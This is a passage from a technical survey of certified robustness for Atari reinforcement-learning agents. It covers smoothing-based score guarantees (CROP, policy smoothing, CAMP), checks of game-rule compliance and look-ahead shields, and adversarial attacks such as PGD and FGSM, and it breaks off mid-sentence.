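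The tests used S-DQN built on the standard DQN and an ℓ∞ attack budget of 0.05, or almost 13 grey levels. In Freeway, ordinary PGD lowered the score only from 34.0 to 32.0, but S-PGD lowered it to 6.6. In Road Runner, the score fell from 47,480 to 17,740 under PGD and to zero under S-PGD. The Pong score barely changed, at 19.4 under PGD and 18.4 under S-PGD. Earlier tests that used ordinary PGD may therefore have overstated the robustness of smoothed agents.

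S-PGD may still be too weak. Its published pseudocode draws one noise sample per step, but the agent averages over many, so an attack that also averaged might find more damaging perturbations.

These results are consistent with the certificates, which cover much smaller changes. A change of 0.05 to every pixel value in a four-frame stack has an ℓ2 size of 8.4, more than 100 times this agent's average radius in any of the three games.

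The version built on RADIAL held up better, scoring 20.8 in Pong, 32.0 in Freeway and 13,020 in Road Runner under S-PGD at the same budget. RADIAL without smoothing scored −21.0, 21.0 and 620 under PGD. At a budget of 0.01, however, smoothing did not help. RADIAL alone averaged 0.947 over the three games and the smoothed version 0.928, where 1 is the best score.

### The cost of many copies

Running a DQN on 10,000 noisy copies took Wu and colleagues between 2 and 9 seconds on graphics processors. Live play allows about 67 milliseconds per move, so this is at least 30 times too slow. Computing the radii for ten episodes of 500 decisions took between 2.5 and 12.5 hours.

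If the time grows in proportion to the number of copies, 100 copies would take 20 to 90 milliseconds, plus the time for S-DQN's denoiser. That is close to real time on the same hardware. But the safety margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. One compromise is to choose moves from 100 copies during play and certify the recorded observations afterwards with 10,000. The certificates would arrive too late to affect the game but would still measure how robust the agent's decisions were.

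## Can a minimum final score be guaranteed?

In a deterministic game, certifying every action in an episode also guarantees the final score, but a single uncertified action removes that guarantee, even if that action has little effect on the score.

Many of an agent's moves have little effect on its score. Kumar and colleagues point out that a Pong agent's actions matter much more when the ball is close to its paddle than when the ball is far away or retreating. A proof that guarantees a minimum score can therefore allow some actions to change. Researchers have built such proofs by searching through the possible courses of play and by sampling many noisy games.

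### Following every branch

Wu and colleagues use both approaches in CROP. Their search uses the same smoothed agent whose single actions CROP certifies. This agent averages its action values over many noisy copies of each observation.

At each decision, this agent has a whole list of radii. Let p₁ be the average value of its best action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let pₖ₊₁ be the rescaled value of the action ranked k + 1. As long as the perturbation is smaller than

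rₖ = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(pₖ₊₁)],

the agent will choose one of its top k actions. For example, if σ = 0.1 and three actions have rescaled values of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.35, then r₁ is 0.007 and r₂ is 0.039. With a budget of 0.02, an adversary may be able to force the second action but not the third.

The search begins with a budget of zero and plays the game once. At every decision it stores the radii at which other actions become possible. It then raises the budget to the smallest stored radius and returns to the decision where that radius was stored. There it takes the newly possible action and plays on, branching wherever the budget allows more than one action. The lowest score across all branches is the guaranteed score until the budget reaches the next stored radius. The search requires a deterministic game and an emulator that can return to an earlier state.

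The tree can grow exponentially with the length of the game, and each decision takes 10,000 runs of the network. Wu and colleagues measured 2 to 9 seconds for those runs, so a single path of 200 decisions takes between 7 and 30 minutes.

Two shortcuts reduce the work. If two branches reach the same game state, the search continues from that state only once. In games without negative rewards, the search also abandons a branch once its score reaches the lowest final score found so far. The second shortcut does not help in Pong, where each lost point counts as −1.

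The Atari tests covered 200 decisions per game. In Freeway, RADIAL had the highest guaranteed scores, followed by the convex and PGD versions of SA-DQN. For some agents, the guaranteed score equalled the score under a PGD attack over a wide range of budgets. The true worst-case score lies between these two scores, so the guarantee is exact when they are equal. In Pong, the convex SA-DQN agent did best, but the search gave nonzero guarantees only with little noise and small budgets.

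The confidence in these results may be low. Each radius may be wrong with probability α = 0.05, and Wu and colleagues give the confidence in the whole search as 0.95ᴺ, where N is the number of states at which an attack is possible. They expect N to be small because a real attacker can usually tamper with only a few steps. But their threat model allows tampering at every step, and the confidence falls below one half at N = 14. As with the certificates for single actions, a smaller α would solve this, with a moderate downside.

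### Scores from noisy games

CROP's sampling method needs only the final scores of many noisy games. In each game, the agent adds one random noise sample to each observation and acts on the result. It does not average over many noisy copies of the observation, so the defence adds almost no computation during play.

The proof treats all the observations in a game as one long list of numbers. If the adversary can change each observation by up to ε in ℓ2 distance, the whole list can change by at most ε√H over H decisions. For the 500-decision games in these tests, that is about 22.4ε.

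One version of the method guarantees an average score. It takes the average over the noisy games and subtracts

(highest possible score − lowest possible score) × √(2/π) × ε√H/σ.

Scores in a full game of Pong run from −21 to 21. If the total change ε√H equals σ, the formula subtracts 33.5 points, so even a perfect agent is guaranteed an average of only −12.5. Wu and colleagues consider this bound too loose for practical use. It could be tightened, because the smoothed average can fall at most half as steeply as the formula assumes.

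The other version guarantees a percentile. The p-th percentile of the score under attack is at least the p′-th percentile of the score in noisy games without an attack, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

For the median, p is 0.5. If ε√H again equals σ, p′ is 0.16. An agent that scores 21 in 90 percent of its noisy games therefore keeps a median of 21 under attack. This is much better than −12.5, but a median doesn't show how low the scores can fall in the worse half of the games.

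Ten thousand games are also too few to estimate percentiles below about 0.03 percent, so the method certifies nothing once ε√H exceeds about 3.4σ. Covering a one-level change to every pixel value in every observation of a 500-decision game would require a σ about 4.3 times the full range from black to white.

In the experiments, the percentile bound was much closer to the scores under PGD attacks than the average bound was. RADIAL again had the best guarantees in Freeway, and the two SA-DQN versions had the best in Pong. All methods had far stronger guarantees in Freeway than in Pong.

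Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof for this sampling method does not cover an adversary who reacts to the agent's behaviour during the game, because it assumes that the whole sequence of noise is known in advance.

### An adversary that watches the game

Kumar and colleagues closed this gap with a method called policy smoothing. The agent again adds one noise sample to each new frame, but the adversary now has a single budget B for the whole episode:

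√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

where δₜ is the change to the frame at step t and ‖δₜ‖ is its ℓ2 size. The adversary can save this budget for the most important frames and choose each change after seeing everything that has happened so far. It can alter each frame only once, when the frame first appears. The alteration and the noise then stay in place for as long as the frame remains in the agent's four-frame stack.

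The standard smoothing proof assumes that the two distributions of noisy inputs it compares have the same shape and differ only in their centres. An adaptive adversary breaks this assumption. In a game with two frames, for example, the noise on the first frame influences the agent's first action, which the adversary can see. The adversary can then make the second frame brighter after one action and darker after another. The pairs of noisy frames no longer form a shifted copy of the original distribution, because some pairs have moved one way and some the other.

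The new proof starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics. Suppose the agent wins with probability p when nobody attacks. Among all sets of outcomes with probability p, the lemma identifies the one that an attack would make least likely. This set can be very complicated when the adversary is adaptive, so Kumar and colleagues simplify the adversary in steps that never make the worst case milder.

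The first step is to remove the adversary's random choices. This is possible because an adversary that randomizes is choosing among fixed plans, and one of those plans must do at least as much damage as the average. The second step is to let the adversary put any unspent budget into the last frame.

The proof next merges the changes to different frames, working back from the end. Once the steps before j have happened, the adversary's remaining budget is known. Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction, so the worst-case probability depends only on the total size of the remaining change, not on which pixels change or how the adversary divides the change between frames j and j + 1. The proof can therefore move all of the change into one pixel of frame j. Repeating this for earlier frames moves the entire budget into one pixel of the first frame.

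Only one random number now matters, the noise in that pixel. In the worst case, the agent wins exactly when this noise is below some threshold c. Without an attack, this happens with probability Φ(c/σ). Setting that equal to p gives c = σΦ⁻¹(p). The attack adds B to the pixel, so the noise must now be below c − B for the agent to win. The probability of this is Φ((c − B)/σ), which gives

P(win under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

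If the agent wins 99 percent of its noisy games, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. An adversary with B = σ reduces this to 1.33, and Φ(1.33) is about 0.91, so the agent still wins at least 91 percent of the time. The guarantee falls to 63 percent at B = 2σ and to 25 percent at B = 3σ.

The same formula limits how far a smoothed network's average output can fall at a single decision, but here it applies to a whole game and an adaptive opponent. CROP's percentile bound is the special case where the event is scoring above a given number and B is ε√H.

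No better formula is possible without using more information about the game or the agent. Kumar and colleagues show this with a one-move game in which the agent's action depends on whether one noisy pixel is below a threshold, and only one action earns a reward. In this game, the attack lowers the win rate exactly to the bound. They note in the published version that putting the entire perturbation into the first frame is not necessarily the best attack in other games.

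The guarantee can be far too pessimistic for a particular agent. An agent that always moves up in Freeway gets the same average score whatever the adversary shows it. Its guaranteed score still falls as B grows, because the formula uses only the scores and doesn't account for the agent ignoring the screen.

### From a win rate to a score

For games with more than two possible results, policy smoothing applies the formula to every score threshold. If scores are whole numbers from zero up, the average score is the probability of at least one point, plus the probability of at least two, and so on. An invented agent shows the calculation for B = σ:

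| Result | Without an attack | Guaranteed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 point | 0.999 | 0.982 |
| At least 2 points | 0.990 | 0.908 |
| At least 3 points | 0.900 | 0.611 |
| At least 4 points | 0.500 | 0.159 |
| Average score | 3.39 | 2.66 |

The rarer results lose most, so a reliable agent keeps more of its score than an erratic one with the same average.

The true probabilities are unknown, and the researchers estimate them from m noisy games. To allow for bad luck in the sample, they subtract

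√(ln(2/α) / 2m)

from the probability of reaching each threshold. With confidence 1 − α, this margin is wide enough for all the thresholds at once. For 10,000 games and 95 percent confidence, it is 0.0136. Games with only two results allow a smaller margin, because the exact binomial distribution applies.

The number of games therefore limits the certifiable budget. Even if the agent scores perfectly in all 10,000 games, its estimated probability of a perfect score is only 0.986, or 0.9997 in a win-or-lose game. The table shows the largest budget at which such an agent is still guaranteed half its perfect score, at 95 percent confidence.

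| Noisy games, all perfect | Games with many possible scores | Win-or-lose games |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.10σ | 1.89σ |
| 1,000 | 1.72σ | 2.75σ |
| 10,000 | 2.21σ | 3.43σ |
| 100,000 | 2.63σ | 4.01σ |

Running more games raises the limit only slowly. Kumar and colleagues took about 1.4 seconds to run each shortened game of Freeway, so 10,000 games took almost four hours. Ten times as many would take about 38 hours and raise the limit by 19 percent. Raising σ increases every limit in proportion, but the agent then has to play with more noise.

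### One point of Pong, 250 moves of Freeway

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on shortened versions of Pong and Freeway. Pong ended after one point, usually after around 100 decisions, and the agent received 1 for winning the point and 0 for losing it. Freeway used the hard setting and stopped after 250 decisions, or about 17 seconds of play. They computed each certificate from 10,000 games, at a confidence level of 95 percent.

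They trained a standard DQN on noisy frames for 10 million steps. Training on Freeway was unstable, so they trained five agents at each noise level and kept the best. The emulator also repeated the agent's previous action at random moments. Without this randomness, an agent could memorize a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, so tampering with the frames would have no effect.

In one-point Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed win rate was higher than an undefended agent's win rate under an actual attack. The comparison is strong because the guarantee covers every attack within the budget, while the undefended agent faced only the attacks the researchers tried. The researchers report the same result for the pole-balancing task CartPole but not for Freeway. They plot the guarantees as curves and don't list the values.

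The method failed on a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, because the guaranteed score was no longer clearly better than the undefended agent's score under attack. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the worst case in their proof, where one perturbation can ruin all future rewards. In Pong, a lost point has little effect on the next one, because only the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over. An adversary therefore has to attack each round separately. The budget it needs grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the amount of noise the agent can tolerate does not.

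An idealized example suggests that the number of sampled games may matter even more. Suppose a game has 21 independent rounds, and the agent wins each with probability 0.99. An adversary with B = 4.6σ can perturb every round by σ, which lowers the win rate to 0.91 at worst and leaves the agent with about 19 wins. The formula for the whole game would guarantee an average of 16.5 wins if the probabilities were known exactly, but at most 0.2 if they were estimated from 10,000 games.

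In this example, the assumption that one perturbation can ruin the whole game lowers the guarantee by two or three wins, and the sampling margin removes nearly all the remaining wins. At such a large budget, almost the entire guarantee depends on events too rare for 10,000 games to measure. Certifying rounds separately would avoid much of this loss but would require a guarantee that holds for every possible starting position of a round.

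### Training for a higher guarantee

Policy smoothing adds noise to the agent's frames during training but does not otherwise specify how to train it. *CAMP in the Odyssey* keeps the same certificate and changes the training so that the agent plays better under noise. CAMP stands for certified-radius-maximizing policy.

Its derivation turns the certificate around. Instead of fixing the budget and asking for the guaranteed score, it fixes a target score and asks how large the budget can be. If scores lie between A and B′, and the target is ξ, the target holds for every total perturbation up to

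σ × [Φ⁻¹((average noisy score − A)/(B′ − A)) − Φ⁻¹((ξ − A)/(B′ − A))].

For a win-or-lose game, this is the policy-smoothing formula solved for the budget. An agent that wins 99 percent of its noisy games and has a target of 91 percent gets a budget of about σ, as before. A higher average score under noise allows a larger budget, but the formula does not provide a quantity that ordinary training can adjust at each step.

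CAMP therefore works on individual decisions. If a₁ and a₂ are the two highest-rated actions on a noisy observation, it adds the penalty

λ × max(0, η − [Q(s + noise, a₁) − Q(s + noise, a₂)]),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty falls as the gap between the two actions widens. The threshold η is the difference between the highest and lowest action values in the current batch, so training almost always has a reason to widen the gap further. A wider gap makes the action harder to change, but the final certificate does not rely on the gap and uses only the scores of noisy games.

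Adding the penalty directly to DQN training made the network overestimate its action values. CAMP avoids this with two networks. A reference network learns action values in the usual way from noisy frames. The primary network, which plays the game, learns to imitate the reference network's preferences while the penalty widens the gap between its top action and the runner-up. Training also uses the reference network to check that the primary network's top action is better than the runner-up, so that it does not reinforce mistakes.

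For the Atari games, the reference network trained for 10 million steps. The primary network started as a copy and trained for another million steps while the reference network stayed fixed. The experiments used one-point Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist, with noise of σ = 12.75 or 25.5 grey levels (5 or 10 percent of the range from black to white). Each certificate again used 10,000 noisy games.

CAMP's guaranteed scores were higher than those of agents trained only with Gaussian noise. The difference was clearest at these whole-episode budgets:

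| Game | Budgets with the clearest gains, in grey levels | Training time, CAMP | Training time, noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-point Pong | 11.25 to 63.75 | 27.9 GPU-hours | 12.7 GPU-hours |
| Freeway | 38.25 to 102 | 29.8 GPU-hours | 14.6 GPU-hours |
| Bank Heist | 0 to 76.5 | 20.1 GPU-hours | 19.6 GPU-hours |

The Atari gains were modest. The paper's headline result, a doubling of the guaranteed return, comes from CartPole, where an observation contains only a few numbers. The comparison also slightly favours CAMP, because its primary network trained for a million steps beyond the 10 million that both methods received. CAMP did not make the agents worse in games without noise. Its agent won 91 percent of Pong points, compared with 90 percent for the ordinary agent, and both averaged 4.00 in Freeway.

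CAMP also raised the agents' scores under actual attacks in most of the tests.

### How much is a budget of 102?

The largest budget in these Atari results, 102, is less large than it looks next to the one-level budgets that SA-DQN and RADIAL use, because it is an ℓ2 budget for the whole episode, while theirs is an ℓ∞ budget that applies to each observation separately.

Changing every pixel in a frame by one grey level has an ℓ2 size of 84, so an adversary that uses its full budget of 102 on one frame can change each pixel by 102/84, or about 1.2 levels. If it spreads the budget evenly over all 250 frames of the shortened Freeway game, each pixel changes by only 0.08 of a level. If pixels can change only by whole levels, the adversary can change 10,404 pixels by one level over the whole game, or about 42 per frame.

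Changing every pixel in all 250 frames by one grey level gives a total ℓ2 change of 1,328, thirteen times the budget of 102. To guarantee half of a perfect Freeway score against a change that large, using 10,000 games, policy smoothing would need a σ of about 600 grey levels, more than twice the range from black to white. Bound propagation, by contrast, certified every action of one SA-DQN agent in its recorded Freeway games against a one-level change to every pixel.

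The whole-episode budget covers some attacks that a one-level ℓ∞ budget excludes. With a budget of 102, an adversary can change a single pixel by 102 levels, or 100 pixels by about 10 levels each, in whichever frame matters most. The guarantee also accounts for random events in the game, whereas the action certificates from a recorded episode apply only to the screens that appeared in it.

The sampling limit makes the larger budgets less impressive. The next table gives the highest guarantee any agent could receive from 10,000 games with σ = 25.5, at 95 percent confidence, even with a perfect score in every game.

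| Whole-episode budget | Change per pixel, if spent on one frame | Highest guarantee, many possible scores | Highest guarantee, win or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.75 | 0.15 levels | 96% | 99.8% |
| 38.25 | 0.46 levels | 76% | 97% |
| 63.75 | 0.76 levels | 39% | 82% |
| 76.5 | 0.91 levels | 21% | 67% |
| 102 | 1.21 levels | 4% | 29% |

In Freeway, which has many possible scores, an agent that scored 4 points in every noisy game would be guaranteed only about 0.15 points at a budget of 102, so any gain from CAMP at that budget must be tiny in absolute terms. The gains in one-point Pong are more meaningful, because the highest possible guarantee is still 82 percent at the top of the range. With σ = 12.75, the limits are much lower at every budget.

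### Measuring the effect of an attack with a divergence

In *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2024) use another method to obtain a guaranteed average. It relies on f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. An f-divergence is an average of some function f of the ratio between the probabilities the two distributions give to each outcome.

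The method calculates how far an attack can move the distribution of noisy games, then finds the lowest average score among all distributions within that distance. Every attack within the budget produces one of these distributions, so the average score under attack is guaranteed not to fall below this minimum. Finding the minimum is a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve reliably.

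The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common member of the family, shows how this works. For Gaussian noise, a shift of ℓ2 size d produces a divergence of d²/2σ². The divergences at successive steps of a game add up, even when each change depends on what happened earlier, so an adaptive adversary with a whole-episode budget B can produce a divergence of at most B²/2σ². If R is the score of a noisy game, the guaranteed average is the largest value over all λ > 0 of

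−λ × ln(average of e^(−R/λ)) − λB²/2σ².

For an agent that wins 99 percent of its noisy games and an adversary with B = σ, the divergence bound guarantees a win rate of 78 percent, compared with 91 percent from policy smoothing. The divergence is a single number, so it discards some information about how the noise distribution shifts. For Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 budget, the policy-smoothing bound is already the best possible when the probabilities are known exactly, so an f-divergence could improve on it only through smaller sampling margins. The main advantage of divergences is that they are also available for other kinds of noise and can give guarantees in other norms.

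Guarantees that give bad outcomes extra weight are harder to keep than guarantees of the average. Without an attack, the agent that wins 99 percent of its noisy games still wins four fifths of the worst 5 percent of them. Under the policy-smoothing bound, an adversary with B = 0.68σ could raise the share of lost games from 1 to 5 percent. The guaranteed win rate among the worst 5 percent would then be zero, although the guaranteed win rate over all games would still be 95 percent.

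## Do trained agents keep to rules such as not losing a life?

An agent with a guaranteed average score can still make a serious mistake, such as overheating its gun and losing a life in a game it goes on to win. Ruling out such mistakes requires a written rule and a check of every way the game can unfold. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, ran such checks on seven trained agents that saw the true screen. Every agent broke more than half of the rules.

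### Writing the rules down

Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 game-rule properties by hand. (Their paper gives the number of games as both 30 and 31.) They call the choice of rules highly subjective. The rules include not losing a life, for every game that has lives, and much stricter demands, such as bowling a strike every time.

A program has to recognize unsafe states, meaning those that break a rule. The console holds the full state of a game in 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers, but working out what the bytes mean proved difficult even for simple rules, so the program uses easier signals to label states. The emulator, the software that imitates the console, reports the number of lives, and a drop in that number marks a lost life. The program detects other events from the score. In Boxing, 100 hits from the opponent knock the player out, so the program adds up the lost points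 and labels the state unsafe when they reach 100.

For the remaining rules, the program examines the picture. In the shooting game Assault, for example, the gun overheats if the player fires too often, and a bar in the corner of the screen shows the heat. Labels that depend on pixels took the most work and are the most likely to contain mistakes. If a state is labelled wrongly, proving that an agent never reaches it shows little about whether the agent keeps to the rule.

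Some rules are much easier to keep than others. A rule is "shallow" if the agent could always have avoided breaking it by acting differently in the ten frames before the violation. The overheating rule in Assault is shallow, because the agent only has to stop firing just before the bar fills. A rule is "minimal" if an agent has to keep it to reach even 10 percent of the human reference score. Hitting at least one pin in Bowling is minimal. It isn't shallow, because the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the bad throw.

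### Thirty starts, thirty games

Most methods for verifying a controller need a mathematical description of its environment. Atari games have none, because their workings are hidden inside the emulator. Giacobbe and Kroening instead played the games through and checked every state reached.

This can amount to a proof because nothing in a game is random once it has started, and the agents they tested always respond to the same history in the same way. Each starting point therefore leads to exactly one course of play. Researchers usually add variety by making the agent wait for a random number of moves at the start. Giacobbe and Kroening ran each agent from 30 starting points, after 0 to 29 idle moves. If none of the 30 runs reaches an unsafe state, the agent keeps the rule in every possible game from those starts. (The usual random delay is between 0 and 30 moves, so the check may miss one.)

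If the game were random, the same 30 runs without a violation would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the agent breaks the rule in fewer than about one game in ten. The method works on large networks because it only has to run them.

The proof does not cover other kinds of randomness that researchers often add. With sticky actions, the emulator repeats the previous action with a fixed probability, often 25 percent, at every frame. With random frame skips, each action lasts for three, four or five frames. With three possible lengths per action, 20 actions can play out in about 3.5 billion ways, far too many to run. The emulator also fills the console's memory with random values at start-up, but the check treats them as fixed. Each game stopped after five minutes, so an agent that passed could still break the rule later.

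The check also assumes that nobody tampers with the screen, because tampering that changes even one action can take the game off the course the check covered.

### Which rules the agents broke

Giacobbe and Kroening ranked 29 learning methods by the number of games in which each had a top-five score. They kept the highest-ranked methods that had published trained agents (Ape-X, A3C, IQN and Rainbow) and added DQN for comparison. Some methods had more than one implementation, so there were seven agents in total.

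Across 301 checks, covering seven agents and 43 rules, the agent kept the rule in 72 (24 percent). All seven agents broke 24 of the rules, and all seven kept only four, which account for 28 of the 72 successes. Results differed between agents on the remaining 15 rules, with 44 successes in 105 checks. IQN had the most safe runs, followed by A3C and Ape-X, but no method kept the rules in even half of its runs. The paper concludes that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

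How difficult people find a rule was a poor predictor of whether the agents would break it. Some agents satisfied rules against dying, while every agent overheated the gun in Assault. Three of the four rules that all the agents kept are minimal ones, which an agent can hardly break and still score. Training on the score apparently teaches an agent the rules it needs to make progress, but not necessarily the others.

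Agents with higher scores kept the rules more often. The correlation was 0.69, so score accounts for about half of the variation in safety (0.69² = 0.48). Part of this correlation is built in, because some labels come from the score itself and losing lives can end a game early.

In most checks, the agent kept the rule in either all 30 runs or none. Giacobbe and Kroening take this as evidence that random variation has little effect on the results. The results could also agree because the runs are very similar, differing only by a short delay at the start.

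### A shield that plays ahead

Many of the violations looked avoidable, so Giacobbe and Kroening added a shield that uses the emulator to simulate possible continuations for H steps before each move. The agent takes the action it rates highest among those that can begin a safe H-step path. In Freeway, for example, the shield blocks "up" when that move would put the chicken in front of a car. If no action can begin such a path, the agent plays its original choice.

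With n legal actions, there are up to nᴴ paths to try. For the console's full set of 18 actions, this is 5,832 paths at H = 3, about 1.9 million at H = 5 and 3.6 trillion at H = 10. The shield rarely has to try them all, because it first simulates the agent's own choices, searches for alternatives only if those lead to a violation, and stores unsafe paths from one move to the next. The computation still grows exponentially with H, so the shield can't feasibly look far enough ahead to prevent a bad throw in Bowling, which would take hundreds of frames.

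A short look-ahead can also miss a disaster that is already certain. If a submarine in Seaquest has oxygen for 20 more steps but needs 25 to reach the surface, a shield with H = 5 won't detect the problem until the oxygen is almost gone, which is far too late.

Shallow rules don't have this problem, because a violation never becomes unavoidable more than ten frames before it happens. If the agent can stay safe for well over ten frames, it can stay safe indefinitely, and the shield will find another safe path at the next move. This argument holds only if the rule is shallow in every situation, which Giacobbe and Kroening expected of these rules but did not prove.

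With the shield set to H = 5, a DQN agent and an IQN agent both kept all the shallow rules in all 30 runs, without further training. (The paper's introduction reports that H = 3 was enough.) The shield also helped with some harder rules that the agents had already kept in most runs, but it did not help with many others. The DQN agent still broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, and the IQN agent broke 21.

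The shielded agents scored only marginally more on average than the originals. Giacobbe and Kroening suggest that this is why training doesn't remove the violations, since an agent that learns from the score would gain little by avoiding them.

### Shields that learn how the game works

The emulator shield needs a copy of the game that it can run ahead of the real one, and is too slow for training, which takes millions of moves. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) replaced the emulator with a world model, a network that learns from experience to predict how the game will continue. They also trained a backup policy solely to avoid unsafe states.

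At each decision, the shield uses the world model to simulate 512 possible futures that begin with the agent's proposed action. Each simulation runs for 15 steps, and another network estimates the risk beyond that point, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play. If at least 99 percent of the futures look safe, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise, the backup policy selects the action.

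Over 40 million frames of training, the shield reduced violations from 11,726 to 8,579 in Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest. The best score in a single game rose from 34,753 to 57,504 in Assault but fell from 11,400 to 7,040 in Seaquest. Each figure comes from one training run.

Goodall and Belardinelli's *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended the tests to five games with a newer world model, DreamerV3. They used labels from the 2021 study and sticky actions, again with one training run per game:

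| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

Violations fell by 97 percent in Kung-Fu Master but by only 21 percent in Enduro, a driving game in which the rule is not to crash. Ordinary Rainbow and IQN agents crashed less often in Enduro than the shielded agent, with 108,000 and 129,012 violations. These totals cover all of training, including the early stages when the world model and the backup policy had learned very little, so they don't show how often the finished agents break the rules.

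The method gives a probability bound, which is much weaker than a proof that the agent never breaks a rule. When 99 percent of the simulated futures are safe, the bound allows for an error of 9 percentage points, so the next 30 steps, or two seconds of play, are safe with a probability of at least 90 percent. The agent could still break a rule in up to one in ten such stretches.

The bound also holds only if the world model is accurate. For an error of 0.09 over 30 steps, the model's probabilities for the next state must be within 0.09/30 = 0.003 of the true ones in total variation, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that requiring this in every state is a strong assumption, and they did not show that DreamerV3 meets it in any Atari game.

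### Rules that depend on the past

The latest version of this approach, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), can handle rules that depend on earlier events. It pairs the game with a small automaton, which moves between a fixed set of states as events occur. One of its rules for Seaquest requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. No single screen shows whether the agent has broken this rule, but an automaton with about 30 states can count the steps. The other rule forbids running out of oxygen, being hit, and surfacing without a diver.

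RECREG also changes what the shield simulates after a proposed action. The 2023 shield simulates the agent's own policy, so it can reject an action because of a later mistake that the backup policy would have prevented. RECREG simulates the backup policy instead, which tests whether the agent could still recover.

These figures are averages over five training runs with sticky actions. The penalty method subtracts from the reward whenever the agent breaks the rule.

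| Seaquest rule | Measure | DreamerV3, no shield | Penalty method | 2023 shield | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diver, oxygen and hits | Violation rate (× 10⁻⁴) | 5.30 | 9.83 | 4.20 | 4.43 |
| | Score | 2,440 | 706 | 2,350 | 3,140 |
| Surface within 30 steps | Violation rate (× 10⁻⁴) | 17.9 | 1.86 | 2.00 | 2.52 |
| | Score | 2,440 | 580 | 2,480 | 2,700 |

RECREG clearly helped with the 30-step rule, cutting the violation rate by 86 percent. The improvement on the other rule is within the variation between training runs. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that this rule closely matches good play, so the unshielded agent already had a low violation rate. If the rate counts violations per step, RECREG still broke the rule about once every 2,300 steps.

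In theory, RECREG offers a stronger guarantee than these results show. The shield has a risk allowance at each step, and if the allowances add up to no more than ε, the agent provably keeps the rule for the whole game with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This holds for any agent, provided that the backup policy is safe enough at the start and the shield measures the risk correctly. But in Seaquest, every step had an allowance of 0.01 and a game can last 27,000 steps, so the allowances can add up to 270. The theorem then guarantees nothing, because 1 − ε is below zero.

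Measuring the risk correctly is also unrealistic for Atari. When the workings of the game are unknown, one version of the guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every state many times. The console's 128 bytes of memory alone have about 10³⁰⁸ possible settings. Goodall and Belardinelli limit their formal guarantees to problems small enough to list every state in a table.

*Guardian* (2025) tested another safety guard on Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Q\*bert, Bank Heist and Hero, where the guard scored higher than five alternatives. The paper mainly measured the average score, which doesn't show how often the agents broke any particular rule.

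### Rules under a tampered screen

No published study appears to have certified that an Atari agent keeps to a game rule while an adversary alters its screen images. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* presents the closest method, which it tested in a driving simulator.

The driving agent has two networks. One estimates the positions of nearby cars from an image, and the other uses those positions to choose an action. The method bounds how far a perturbation can shift the estimated positions, then uses bounds on the action values to list every action the adversary might be able to force. It explores the resulting branches in the simulator, much as CROP does, but looks for unsafe states instead of the lowest score. If the agent's car doesn't collide with or come too close to another car in any branch, the agent is safe at that budget, and the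 method tries a larger one.

The tests covered 5, 10 or 15 steps. The adversary could rarely force a different action, so most possible branches never arose, and at 15 steps the search visited fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible nodes. As with the Atari agents, the certificates depended on how the agents were trained, and ordinarily trained driving agents received no meaningful certificates. An Atari agent makes 15 decisions in about one second, but a rule about losing lives has to hold for several minutes.

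*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach to games with random events. It collects all the actions that an adversary could cause at each state. A model checker, a program that analyses every possible course of events, then finds the highest probability of breaking the rule. In a small example, an agent moves among five numbered positions and never reaches position 2. When an adversary can misreport the agent's position by one, the probability of reaching position 2 rises from 0 to 1.

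The method tries every allowed change to one feature of the state, such as a position. This is easy when the feature is an integer that can change by only a few units. Trying every change to an entire Atari observation is impossible, so a version for Atari would need to compute bounds on the network's outputs instead.

Existing results imply one such guarantee, for the rule "never concede a point" in Pong. Every action in the convex SA-DQN agent's recorded 21–0 wins had a certificate, so no adversary within the budget could have made the agent concede a point in those games. Zhang and colleagues didn't present their result as a guarantee about a game rule. Computing the same certificates along all 30 runs of an exhaustive check would extend the guarantee to every start in that check, provided the agent keeps the rule on untampered screens and every one of its actions has a certificate.

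A shield could enforce shallow rules without a certificate for the network. Giacobbe and Kroening's shield simulates the game from its true state, so changes to the agent's observation don't affect which actions it blocks. If the rule is shallow and the look-ahead is long enough, the agent will keep the rule however badly the adversary distorts the picture. Nobody seems to have tested this. The shield would also need the true game state, which an agent that has only the screen does not have.

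## How do certificates compare with attacks?

An agent's true worst-case score lies between the certified score, which no adversary within the budget can push it below, and the score an attack has already pushed it down to. The gap between the two depends on both the strength of the attack and the tightness of the proof.

### How attacks choose the pixels

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes a single step. It calculates for every pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would do more to turn the network away from its preferred action, then moves each pixel by the full allowance in that direction:

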